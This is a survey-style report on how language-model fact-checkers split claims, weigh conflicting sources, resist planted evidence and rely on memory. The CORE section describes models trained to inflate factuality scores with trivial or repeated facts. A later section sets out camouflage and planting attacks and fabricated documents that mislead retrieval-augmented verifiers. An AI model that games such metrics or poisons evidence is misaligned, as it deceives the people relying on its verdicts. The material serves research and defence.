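A claim can have several errors, and the annotators also counted other kinds, such as unclear pronouns. VeriScore, which extracts only claims it classifies as checkable, made few errors but found only 9 valid claims, compared with MedScore's 28. The sample is only three answers, and Huang and colleagues developed their prompt on similar answers, so the table is stronger evidence that FActScore's prompt suits medical text badly than that MedScore's is the best replacement.

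Biographies are easier to split. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) compared seven splitting methods on biographies that 12 language models each wrote of 500 people. They judged a split by whether it includes everything the sentence states (coverage), adds nothing (coherence) and makes the claims as small as possible (atomicity). Their example sentence calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A good split must include the false claim that Babbage was French, because a verifier can't catch an error that the split has dropped. Depending on the method, the source sentence supported between 86.0% and 98.1% of the atomic claims.

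The average FActScore of the same biographies ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% across seven splitting methods. The lowest average came from a method based on a grammatical parser, which often produced odd fragments. The other six methods, which all prompted a language model, gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%. The parser-based method also ranked GPT-4 third among the 12 models, while every other method ranked it first. The choice of prompt mattered more in the medical study. Checked against medical literature, the same chatbot answers scored 45.3% with FActScore's prompt and 63.0% with MedScore's.

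Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any atomic claim that its source sentence doesn't support. This removes invented details and many claims that omit a condition in the sentence, but the facts those claims should have expressed then go unchecked.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposed three automatic measures of a split. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the atomic claims together cover the original. Correctness is the share of atomic claims that follow from the original. The third measure, semantic entropy, detects repetition by grouping claims that overlap and calculating

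−Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*),

where *P*(*C*) is the share of atomic claims in group *C*. Four separate facts give 1.39 and four versions of one fact give 0.

Qwen3-32B scored 95.7% on completeness and 94.8% on correctness, Mistral NeMo 12B about 80% on both, and Llama 3.2 3B only 24.4% and 10.8%. Llama had by far the highest entropy (2.62, against 0.32 for Qwen), but variety doesn't help if the claims are made up. Qwen's lead may be partly an artefact, because Huang trained the classifier on splits from Qwen3-32B.

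### Raising the score with trivial facts

Even with a perfect split, the score can mislead. Suppose a biography contains ten atomic claims and six are supported, for a score of 60%. If the writer adds ten trivial truths, such as "She was a person" and "She had a career", 16 of the 20 claims are supported and the score is 80%. The four errors are still there. In general, adding *t* trivial truths to a text with *s* supported claims out of *n* gives

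(*s* + *t*) ÷ (*n* + *t*),

which approaches 100% as *t* grows.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to exploit this. One version of each model wrote uninformative biographies, and another repeated easy facts. The table gives the percentage of claims supported before and after applying a filter, also called CORE.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
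|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without the filter, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. In another experiment, the team made about half the supported facts in a set of biographies false, then appended padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. This matters in practice because developers have trained models to maximise such scores.

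CORE works between the split and the check. It first gives each atomic claim a weight,

−log *P*(claim | trivial facts),

where the trivial facts are statements true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". A claim that is 99% likely given those facts gets a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely gets 3.0. CORE then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no selected claim implies another. For example, a split might state that Michael Collins was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. CORE keeps only the last of these, so the text gets credit once.

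When Huang and colleagues applied the filter to the 39 medical claims from MedScore's prompt, it removed both repeated claims but also 9 of the 28 valid ones. Across 300 answers, it discarded about 40% of the claims. The weights also measure how surprising a claim is rather than how much it matters, so a warning that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol may get a low weight even if it is the most important sentence in the answer.

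### True events in a false order

Padding hides false claims among true ones, but a text can also mislead when every atomic claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike's violence leads Amy to leave him and later go out with John. If a retelling puts the outing with John first, the outing appears to have provoked the violence, even though each event did happen.

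The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini divided each summary into events, and the researchers shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Ten events form 45 pairs, of which the easiest level reverses 36 to 40 and the hardest 3 to 6. Annotators checked 200 of the altered texts and found that at least 96% at every level had changed in meaning, while at least 98% kept the events intact.

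The table gives each method's AUROC for telling the true summary from the altered one, where chance is 0.5.

| Method | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 0.509 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 0.688 | 0.586 | 0.642 |

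FActScore did no better than chance, as expected of a method that discards the order. The same model did better when it read the whole text, but it still missed most of the difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the whole-text scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. FActScore's result depends much less on the model, because even a perfect verifier can't detect a wrong order from claims that don't mention it.

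The altered texts do get the order of events wrong, and a split that included "Mike was violent before Amy went out with John" would expose the error. DoveScore, a method from Zheng and colleagues, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts. It scored about 0.65, well above the other methods that split the text but barely above GPT-4o-mini given the whole text.

Checking relations between facts can't catch every misleading text. Morgan Griffith's statement about falling US emissions, for instance, misled by leaving out a later rise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, treats this as a limit on logical checking, because readers infer more than a text states. The survey also found no published criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim will preserve its truth.

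### When splitting improves the verdict

If a fact-checker needs one verdict on the whole text rather than a score, it has to combine the verdicts on the atomic claims. Under the strict rule in *CREDENCE* (2026), the text is refuted if any atomic claim is refuted, undecided if none is refuted but at least one is undecided, and supported otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier missed the false part of a three-part medical claim when it checked the claim whole, but caught it when it checked each part separately. A majority vote would still have labelled the claim supported, because the other two parts were supported.

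*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested whether splitting helps across several verifiers and kinds of text. GPT-4o-mini split the texts using prompts from three earlier systems. It also served as a prompted verifier, alongside the fine-tuned verifiers AlignScore and MiniCheck. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

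| Verifier and text | Not split | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. They explain this with a formula for the gain,

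*A*(parts) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*),

where *A* is the verifier's accuracy, *e* is the chance that one search brings back bad evidence, and *E* is the combined error from splitting the text and searching many times. Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak verifier that is right on 60% of whole texts and 80% of parts gains 11 points. A strong one that is right on 85% and 90% loses 4. The researchers did not measure *E*, so the formula illustrates their explanation without testing it.

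Bad splits caused some of the harm. When GPT-4o corrected errors in the splits of ChatGPT's answers, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with FActScore's prompt rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit answers. So splitting may not reduce a strong verifier's accuracy if the split is good.

On HoVer's multi-hop claims, splitting helped only the larger models. Perhaps this is because those models did their own splitting, whereas Hu and colleagues used the same splitter for every verifier.

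The length of the text also matters. The researchers joined sentences from Bing Chat's answers into texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. The table gives the verifier's F1.

| Sentences in the text | Not split | Best split | Split into nine claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 (two claims) | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 (three claims) | 0.79 |
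| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four claims) | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six claims) | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only did harm, while a moderate split of a longer text helped a good deal. This is stronger evidence than the other test of length, which added the preceding sentences before each Wikipedia claim but kept the claim's original label. If one of those sentences lacked support, a verifier that correctly rejected the longer text would have been marked wrong.

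Splitting also works better when each atomic claim has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), providing evidence specific to each atomic claim raised F1 by about 0.06 on a set of rumours, but repeating the whole claim's evidence for each one barely changed F1. On another dataset, adding atomic claims without evidence of their own lowered F1 by 0.07.

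A better score for the split doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. Huang trained a small splitter to do well on the three DecMetrics measures. All seven fine-tuned verifiers tested were 0.1 to 6.6 points less accurate with its splits than with unsplit claims. Huang partly blames the strict rule for combining verdicts, under which one unsupported side detail makes the whole claim count as unsupported.

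### Restoring the context

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a five-step procedure from an earlier system, VeriFact, that tries to repair the split before any checking starts:

1. Split each sentence into atomic claims.
2. Replace pronouns and incomplete names with full ones.
3. Restore relations of time, cause and comparison that the split has dropped.
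4. Add missing context, such as what the claim presupposes.
5. Check that each claim is concrete and objectively checkable, and revise it if not.

In the museum example, step 3 or 4 should put "on Sundays" back. In Amy's story, step 3 should record that the violence came first.

Llama 3 8B carried out all five steps on 170 answers to questions about misleading information from Japanese social media. Annotators discarded 20 of the resulting claims as unintelligible and found that 175 of the remaining 1,913 were opinions or otherwise impossible to check, so step 5 was far from perfect. The study has no comparison with a plain split, so the benefit of the extra steps is unmeasured.

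Annotators also marked whether each claim directly answered the question or only added side information. For example, "Calling an ambulance normally incurs a fee" is a direct but false answer to the question of whether an ambulance is free in Japan. The table compares accuracy on the two kinds of claim when the verifier had the relevant web page. The last two columns give macro-F1 with only the key passage as evidence, first for the claim alone and then with the original question and full answer added. Both prompts also included the date the claim's evidence was collected. The first four models are open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

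| Verifier | Direct answers (%) | Side information (%) | F1, claim alone | F1, with question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3 | 68.7 | 0.684 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7 | 75.4 | 0.666 | 0.352 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 0.741 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8 | 72.5 | 0.745 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 0.776 | 0.714 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 0.761 | 0.750 |

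All six verifiers were less accurate on direct answers, the claims that matter most, than on side information, though the gap was statistically significant for only three of them. Most claims were side information, so it largely determines any average that weights claims equally. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but was significantly worse than GPT-5.1 on direct answers. The reason for the gap is unclear, but the questions came from circulating rumours, so the direct answers may be about more disputed matters than the background facts.

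The verifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 when they were given only the claim and the key passage. When they had to find the passage among excerpts from up to ten pages, their scores varied more, from 0.52 to 0.71, with GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 scoring highest.

The open models did much worse when the prompt included the surrounding answer. LLM-jp-4 called 93% of the claims supported with the answer and 54% without it, when the true share was 53%. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the open models treated the answer as evidence for its own claims, although the prompt told them to use it only to work out what the claim referred to. For small verifiers, it therefore seems safer to write the missing context into each atomic claim than to attach the whole text. But these claims had already been through the five steps, so the answer had little useful context left to add. It might help more with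 claims from a cruder split.

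## Which evidence a model believes

A search for evidence on an atomic claim may return two passages that disagree. Suppose the claim is that a museum lets children in free on Sundays. One passage confirms it, and another says that everyone pays every day. The table lists the cues a verifier could use to choose between the passages, and whether a careful human checker would rely on them.

| Cue | Would a careful checker use it? |
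|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | To choose what to read, but not to decide what is true |
| Scientific references | Yes, after looking them up |
| Confident or neutral tone | Rarely, since any writer can adopt either |
| Named source | Yes, if the source is in a position to know or has a good record |
| Date | Yes, for anything that can change |
| Length | No |
| Repetition | Only if the reports are independent |
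| Position in the prompt | No |

By these standards, a model should rely on the museum's current price list over a longer, more confidently worded travel blog from 2019, whichever comes first in the prompt.

### Relevance against style

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested several of these cues on five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions that people dispute, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page, they kept the passage that best matched the question. They then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded which side it took. A passage's win rate is

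comparisons in which the model gave the passage's answer ÷ all its comparisons with opposing passages.

Each passage faced at least five opponents, in both orders, so position alone could not decide the result.

Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" passages to find out what makes a passage win. Some edits made a passage more relevant, such as adding keywords or an opening line that stated the question. Others changed the style by adding scientific references or making the text more technical, confident or objective. A control edit added only "Thanks for reading!" Compared with the control, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the style edits mostly made no difference or lowered them. The number of different words in a passage, a rough measure of its length, didn't predict its win rate either.

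The opening line is the clearest sign of a shortcut, because it adds no information about the answer. Another relevance edit added a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, and a careful reader might reasonably respond to that. The style results are also weaker evidence against the models than they look. A language model supplied the scientific references, so a reader who couldn't look them up had good reason to ignore them. In one published example, the "objective" rewrite changed a statement that landlines are "probably more secure" than mobile phones to say only that they "may" be. Weakening a claim this way could make a passage win less often, whatever its tone.

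Passages more similar to the question tended to have a higher win rate in every model except GPT-4, the strongest of the five, but the GPT-4 sample had only 38 passages. No study found for this report repeats these edits on the leading models of late 2026. Later experiments mostly test cues that Wan and colleagues left out of their prompts, such as web addresses and publication dates.

### Source labels and track records

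In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured

*P*(answer A, with sources named) − *P*(answer A, without sources),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to an answer. Because they had made everything up, the models couldn't fall back on memory.

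All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect. When the models were asked directly which source was more credible, their answers usually matched their choices, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they expressed a significant preference for the source they had favoured less.

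A model can also identify the better source without relying on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved after the swap and after a change only in the order of the reports. The last column ignores the direction of the change.

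| Model | Identified the better source (%) | Effect of swapping records | Effect of changing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues treat neither choice as correct, but the records do favour one. If the sources make errors independently and one of the two must be right, the source with the better record is right with probability

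(7/8 × 4/8) ÷ (7/8 × 4/8 + 1/8 × 4/8) = 7/8.

A sound judge would therefore side with that source and change sides after the swap, as GPT-6 Sol always did. Qwen3.5 27B almost never changed sides this way, and the order of the reports, which is irrelevant, affected its choice far more than the swap did.

The prompt can change this. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5 27B rose from 1 to 26 points. Organising those facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points. Neither change had much effect on the smaller Qwen3.5 9B. These scenarios are tidier than web pages, which seldom include a count of the author's past errors.

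A label can also influence a model when nothing supports it. Tang and Lin (*When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, 2026) had models answer yes-or-no questions from a supplied text in medicine, science or law, including claims from the scientific dataset SciFact. They then told each model that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the prompt described that assistant as a specialist and 10.0% when it did not.

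In a cleaner comparison, the specialist and the anonymous assistant gave the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash side with the argument 4 to 6 percentage points more often. The label still had a small effect, averaging 2 points, on four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8.

Disagreement itself did more harm than the label. Suppose a model is right at first with probability *a*. Changing its answers raises accuracy only if it changes wrong answers more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times as often as right ones, which is nine times as often at 90% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% in the test with arguments. Faced with the specialist, it changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its right ones, so its accuracy changed by

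0.082 × 70.0 − 0.918 × 27.7 ≈ −19.7 points.

This loss is weak evidence about real advisers because the assistant in the experiment always contradicted the model, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. A competent specialist would agree with most of the model's right answers, so the model would have fewer chances to abandon them.

### Repeated passages

Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that simply repeating information from less credible sources could reverse the models' preference for institutions. Whether such a reversal is a mistake depends on where the repeated reports came from. Suppose a newspaper is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of question and a blog 70%. Three blogs contradict the newspaper. If the blogs found their information independently and neither answer was likelier to begin with, the odds in favour of the blogs are

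(0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ ÷ (0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.4,

so they are slightly more likely to be right than the newspaper. If two of the blogs copied the third, there is only one report to count and the odds are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.26,

which means the newspaper is right about four times in five.

Models can distinguish repeated reports from independent evidence when the text explains where each report came from. In the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues, repeating a report moved Qwen3.5 27B's choices by only 2 points, and having a second person pass on the same report moved them by 6. Replacing the shared observation with two separate ones moved Qwen's choices by 59 points, GPT-5.4's by 75 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

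Real documents seldom explain their origins so clearly. Two journal articles about one group of patients, for example, can look like two studies. Recognising a common origin may not be enough either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that medical verifiers give too much credit to further evidence from the same trial. Pavlíček and colleagues instruct the model in their fact-checking prompt not to let copied passages outvote conflicting evidence. A model can follow that instruction only if it notices the copying, so removing near-identical passages before the model sees them would also help.

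Training can also reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert's fine-tuning method reduced it by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences.

### Altered and planted evidence

Someone who wants a false claim to pass can tamper with the evidence instead of the claim. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) distinguishes two aims of such attacks. Camouflage hides the evidence that would settle a claim, which pushes the verifier towards "not enough information". Planting adds false evidence to push the verifier towards the wrong verdict. For example, one FEVER claim names the wrong host of a Korean television show. Camouflage would remove or obscure the sentence that names the real hosts, and planting would add a sentence that names the host given in the claim.

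Abdelnabi and Fritz tested camouflage and planting on fine-tuned verifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, and both attacks greatly lowered the verifiers' performance. Camouflage required replacing the original evidence, but planting could work even when that evidence was still available. Planting is therefore the more practical threat on the open web, where an attacker can add new pages but usually can't edit a newspaper's existing ones.

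Prompted models have a similar weakness. In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, Amirshahi (2026) asks whether models reason over evidence or just follow its stance. The figures below come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* by Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), which has the same design as the thesis's study of health questions. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each answered questions about whether a treatment works, with either no document or one. The table gives the percentage of right answers to neutrally worded questions.

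| Document supplied | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Accurate | 98.7 | 98.2 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Misleading, written by people | 43.4 | 37.7 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| Accurate document with its facts reversed | 37.1 | 34.5 | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| Written from scratch by a language model to support the wrong answer | 2.6 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 19.2 |

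On general health questions, the other four models scored between 0.4% and 2.2% with the documents written from scratch. All six models were better at resisting false documents about COVID-19, and Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this may reflect extra training on pandemic misinformation. There were only 27 general health questions and 22 about COVID-19, so a few topics could account for some of the difference.

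These results don't settle the thesis's question, because a model that agrees with a false document may just be following the evidence it was given, as with the altered articles in Shah's test. With a single document, reasoning over the evidence and following its stance usually lead to the same verdict. The model can reach a different verdict only by finding a flaw in the document or by relying on what it learned in training.

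The same doubt applies to part of the thesis's second study, in which five models checked scientific claims from Check-COVID and news rumours from Emergent. Amirshahi found that the models often reversed their verdicts when the stance of the evidence was reversed, but a verifier that goes by its evidence should do that. The more telling findings are that the verdicts were unstable when two documents conflicted and that they depended on the documents' order.

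Amirshahi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered health questions correctly more often when the prompt paired a false document with an accurate one. On general questions whose wording favoured the right answer, it was correct 1.7% of the time when given only a false document written from scratch. Adding an accurate document raised this to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order of the documents. The remaining answers were not necessarily all false, because an answer that reported the conflict without taking a side would not match the correct stance.

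The mix of documents mattered more. When eight of ten passages were accurate, GPT-4.1 was right at least 90% of the time in most conditions. When eight came from the documents written from scratch, it was right on only 4.35% of the general health questions, even with helpful wording. The majority passages also came first in the prompt, so this comparison can't separate the effects of their number and their position.

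In another test, a search model chose the ten passages. About 94% of those it chose for the general health questions were fabricated, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. But the collection held six fabricated documents for every accurate one, and fabrications made up 77% of all the documents. Few real searches would draw on a collection with such a high share of fabrications, though an attacker could come close to that share on a topic about which little has been written.

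### Position in the prompt

In all three comparisons that Amirshahi and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-4.1 did 6 to 8 points better when the accurate document was the second of the two. This consistency suggests a modest preference for the later document, although they conclude that the order made little difference because the margins of error mostly overlapped.

In other experiments, models favour earlier evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested the same piece of evidence at four positions among ten, with neutral text in the other slots. In four of the models, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, the evidence changed the model's stated belief more when it came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) likewise found that early evidence anchors a model's answer and later reasoning fails to correct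 it.

A verifier can also overlook evidence in the middle of a long prompt. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) varied the position of the evidence for a claim within a prompt of fixed length and found that most models were more accurate when it was near the beginning or the end. This result is about finding evidence rather than choosing between conflicting passages, but position could decide a conflict if one side's passage is in the middle.

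The effects vary too much between models for one ordering to suit them all. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), models that reason before answering were generally less sensitive to order, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the most stable. GPT-6 Sol's near-zero order effect in the table above suggests that the problem is fading in some leading models. For models that are still sensitive to order, a fact-checker can run the same claim with the passages in different orders and compare the verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues did this five times in one of their systems and took a vote.

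### Is trusting a source a shortcut?

It is sound judgement to prefer a government registry to a stranger for a date of birth, because registries exist to record such facts. Preferring a government's account of its own success to an independent audit would be a shortcut, because there the same cue, government authorship, is little guide to who is likely to be right. A planted page can also be falsely labelled as coming from a hospital, so it is safer to identify the source from the web address than from the page's description of itself.

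Swapping the source names on two passages shows whether a model uses the source, but not whether it does so well. A better experiment would make the swap under three conditions. In the museum example, the two sources might be the museum and a travel blog.

| What the prompt adds | What a sound verifier should do after the swap |
|---|---|
| The museum has been right about its prices far more often than the blog | Change its verdict |
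| The two have been right equally often | Keep its verdict |
| A dated photograph of today's price board | Keep the verdict that the photograph supports |

A verifier that relies on names will also change its verdict in the second condition, and perhaps in the third. One that ignores sources will fail the first. The tester should also use invented institutions, because the stated record may not override what a model learned about a real museum in training.

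Parts of this experiment have been done. Zhang and colleagues included scenarios in which a trusted record settled the dispute, and most of the stronger models then answered almost perfectly, regardless of how much weight they had given to sources before. Tang and Lin varied how reliable the specialist was said to be. When also told that the specialist might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers, down from 7.8%, and GPT-5.6 Terra changed 9.2%, down from 13.6%. The models therefore respond to more than the word "specialist". There seems to be no available test that combines all three conditions on claim verification.

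Some systems weigh sources partly in code instead of leaving it all to the model. *CoVer* (2026) has a language model decide which side each piece of evidence supports and score its quality, including the authority of its source. Code then adds up the strength of each side, and a final model call checks the claim against the evidence that remains. A human fact-checker can see how much the source contributed and correct a bad score. The sum still counts copies as separate evidence unless an earlier step removes them.

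## Answering from memory instead of the evidence

A large language model learns many facts in training, so it can give the right verdict on a claim without using the evidence in its prompt. A benchmark that counts only right verdicts scores this as highly as careful checking. Memory is less reliable for facts that are new, have changed or received little coverage.

### Knowledge, contaminated benchmarks and published fact-checks

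A verifier can correctly accept the claim that a well-known museum charges €12 for a ticket without using the evidence. The model may have learned the price in training, in which case it could also reject a claim that a ticket costs €20. Or its training data may have included the benchmark, with this claim and its label. Researchers call this contamination, and a memorised label doesn't help the model check any other claim. If the verifier can search, it may also have found a fact-checker's article on the claim and copied the verdict.

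Only knowing the price helps a verifier check new claims, and only until the price changes. Copying a published fact-check is sensible when someone repeats an old falsehood, but it doesn't show that the verifier could check a claim nobody has checked before. V and colleagues warn that verifiers trained on such leaked articles may learn to rely on the fact-checkers' justifications.

Blocking fact-checking sites doesn't remove all hindsight, because other pages published after a claim may also report how the matter turned out. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, removed those sites from AVeriTeC's evidence and dated the remaining pages where they could. Qwen3-14B then labelled 2,513 claims as supported or refuted. Its accuracy was 75.3% with no evidence, 78.2% with pages dated no later than the claim, and 84.4% with all the remaining pages. Much of the final 6.2-point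 gain came from providing evidence for claims that previously had none, since 54% of the claims had no page that could be dated to before the claim. On the other 46%, adding the later and undated pages raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

### Three tests on one claim

A tester can check whether a verifier uses its evidence by withholding the evidence, replacing it with evidence for the opposite conclusion, or choosing facts that changed after the model's training. For example, the claim might say that a museum ticket costs €12, the price the model learned in training.

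| Test | Evidence in the prompt | Verdict based on the evidence | Verdict based on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence withheld | The museum opened in 1974 | not enough information | supported |
| Evidence replaced | A price list that the tester has altered to €15 | refuted | supported |
| Fact changed after training | The museum's new price list, which gives €15 | refuted | supported |

If the model answers "supported" in the first test, its verdict can't have come from the evidence. "Not enough information" is the correct answer, but it doesn't prove that the model would use a price list if it had one. The second test is more informative, because a switch to "refuted" shows that the model based its verdict on the price list.

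A verdict that stays the same could also come from the claim's wording, as with older verifiers that guessed from negation words. The tester can tell the two explanations apart by replacing the museum with an invented one, which keeps the rest of the wording but leaves the model nothing to remember. To check whether the model memorised the price or only the claim's label, the tester can change the price in the claim to €20. The model will reject the new claim if it memorised the price, but will have no basis for a verdict if it memorised only the old label.

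The altered price list and the new one both contradict what the model learned, so the contradiction alone can't show which list is correct. If the model answers €12 from memory, it is right about the forgery but misses the real price rise. Always preferring memory or always preferring evidence will therefore fail in one of the two cases. The model needs information such as the list's date or source to determine whether the list is reliable.

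### When the evidence is missing

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the first of these tests in November 2026. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, every procedure received the same packet of passages, usually eight, and could not search for more. One version mixed the claim's annotated evidence with passages written for other claims on similar subjects. The other contained only passages written for other claims. The prompt for a single verdict included an instruction not to "fill gaps with memorized world knowledge".

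The main aim was to compare three ways of using extra computation: a larger model, a vote over five verdicts, and a multi-role procedure called a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, two model calls propose quotations for or against the claim, and code checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor model then judges what each quotation shows, without seeing the proposer's interpretation. Code derives the verdict, or abstains if no quotation passes. In the table, a firm verdict is any verdict except "not enough information".

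| Procedure | Right with the evidence, of 300 | Firm verdicts without it, of 300 | Firm verdicts that matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, one verdict | 186 | 43 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, one verdict | 156 | 21 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | not tested | not tested |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 38 | 28 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 153 | 25 | 19 |

With the evidence present, the Tribunals scored below the single 9B verdict mainly because, like the 27B model, they left more claims undecided. Using the 9B Tribunal's verdict where it reached one, and the single 9B verdict elsewhere, gave 195 correct answers. This is about as good as the vote and takes about as much computation. The researchers developed the prompts on the 9B model, which may have favoured it.

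Without the evidence, the procedures still gave firm verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims, and 63% to 81% of those verdicts matched the label. Always answering "refuted" would match the label on 35% of the whole sample, so the verdicts were probably not blind guesses. They didn't necessarily come from memory, though, because the models still saw passages written for other claims, and some of these may have been relevant. Other passages misled the models, as when the 9B Tribunal rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. Running the same claims with no passages would help show which verdicts came from memory.

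The instructions and the type of claim probably matter a lot. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025), Llama 3.1 gave a verdict on about half the claims when asked to judge them from memory.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge a FEVER claim and cite sentences from a document. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. The table shows the percentage of claims that received their original correct label, calculated from the published scores. All the claims were originally supported or refuted, so a verifier that depends on the evidence should end near zero.

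| Verifier | Full document | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
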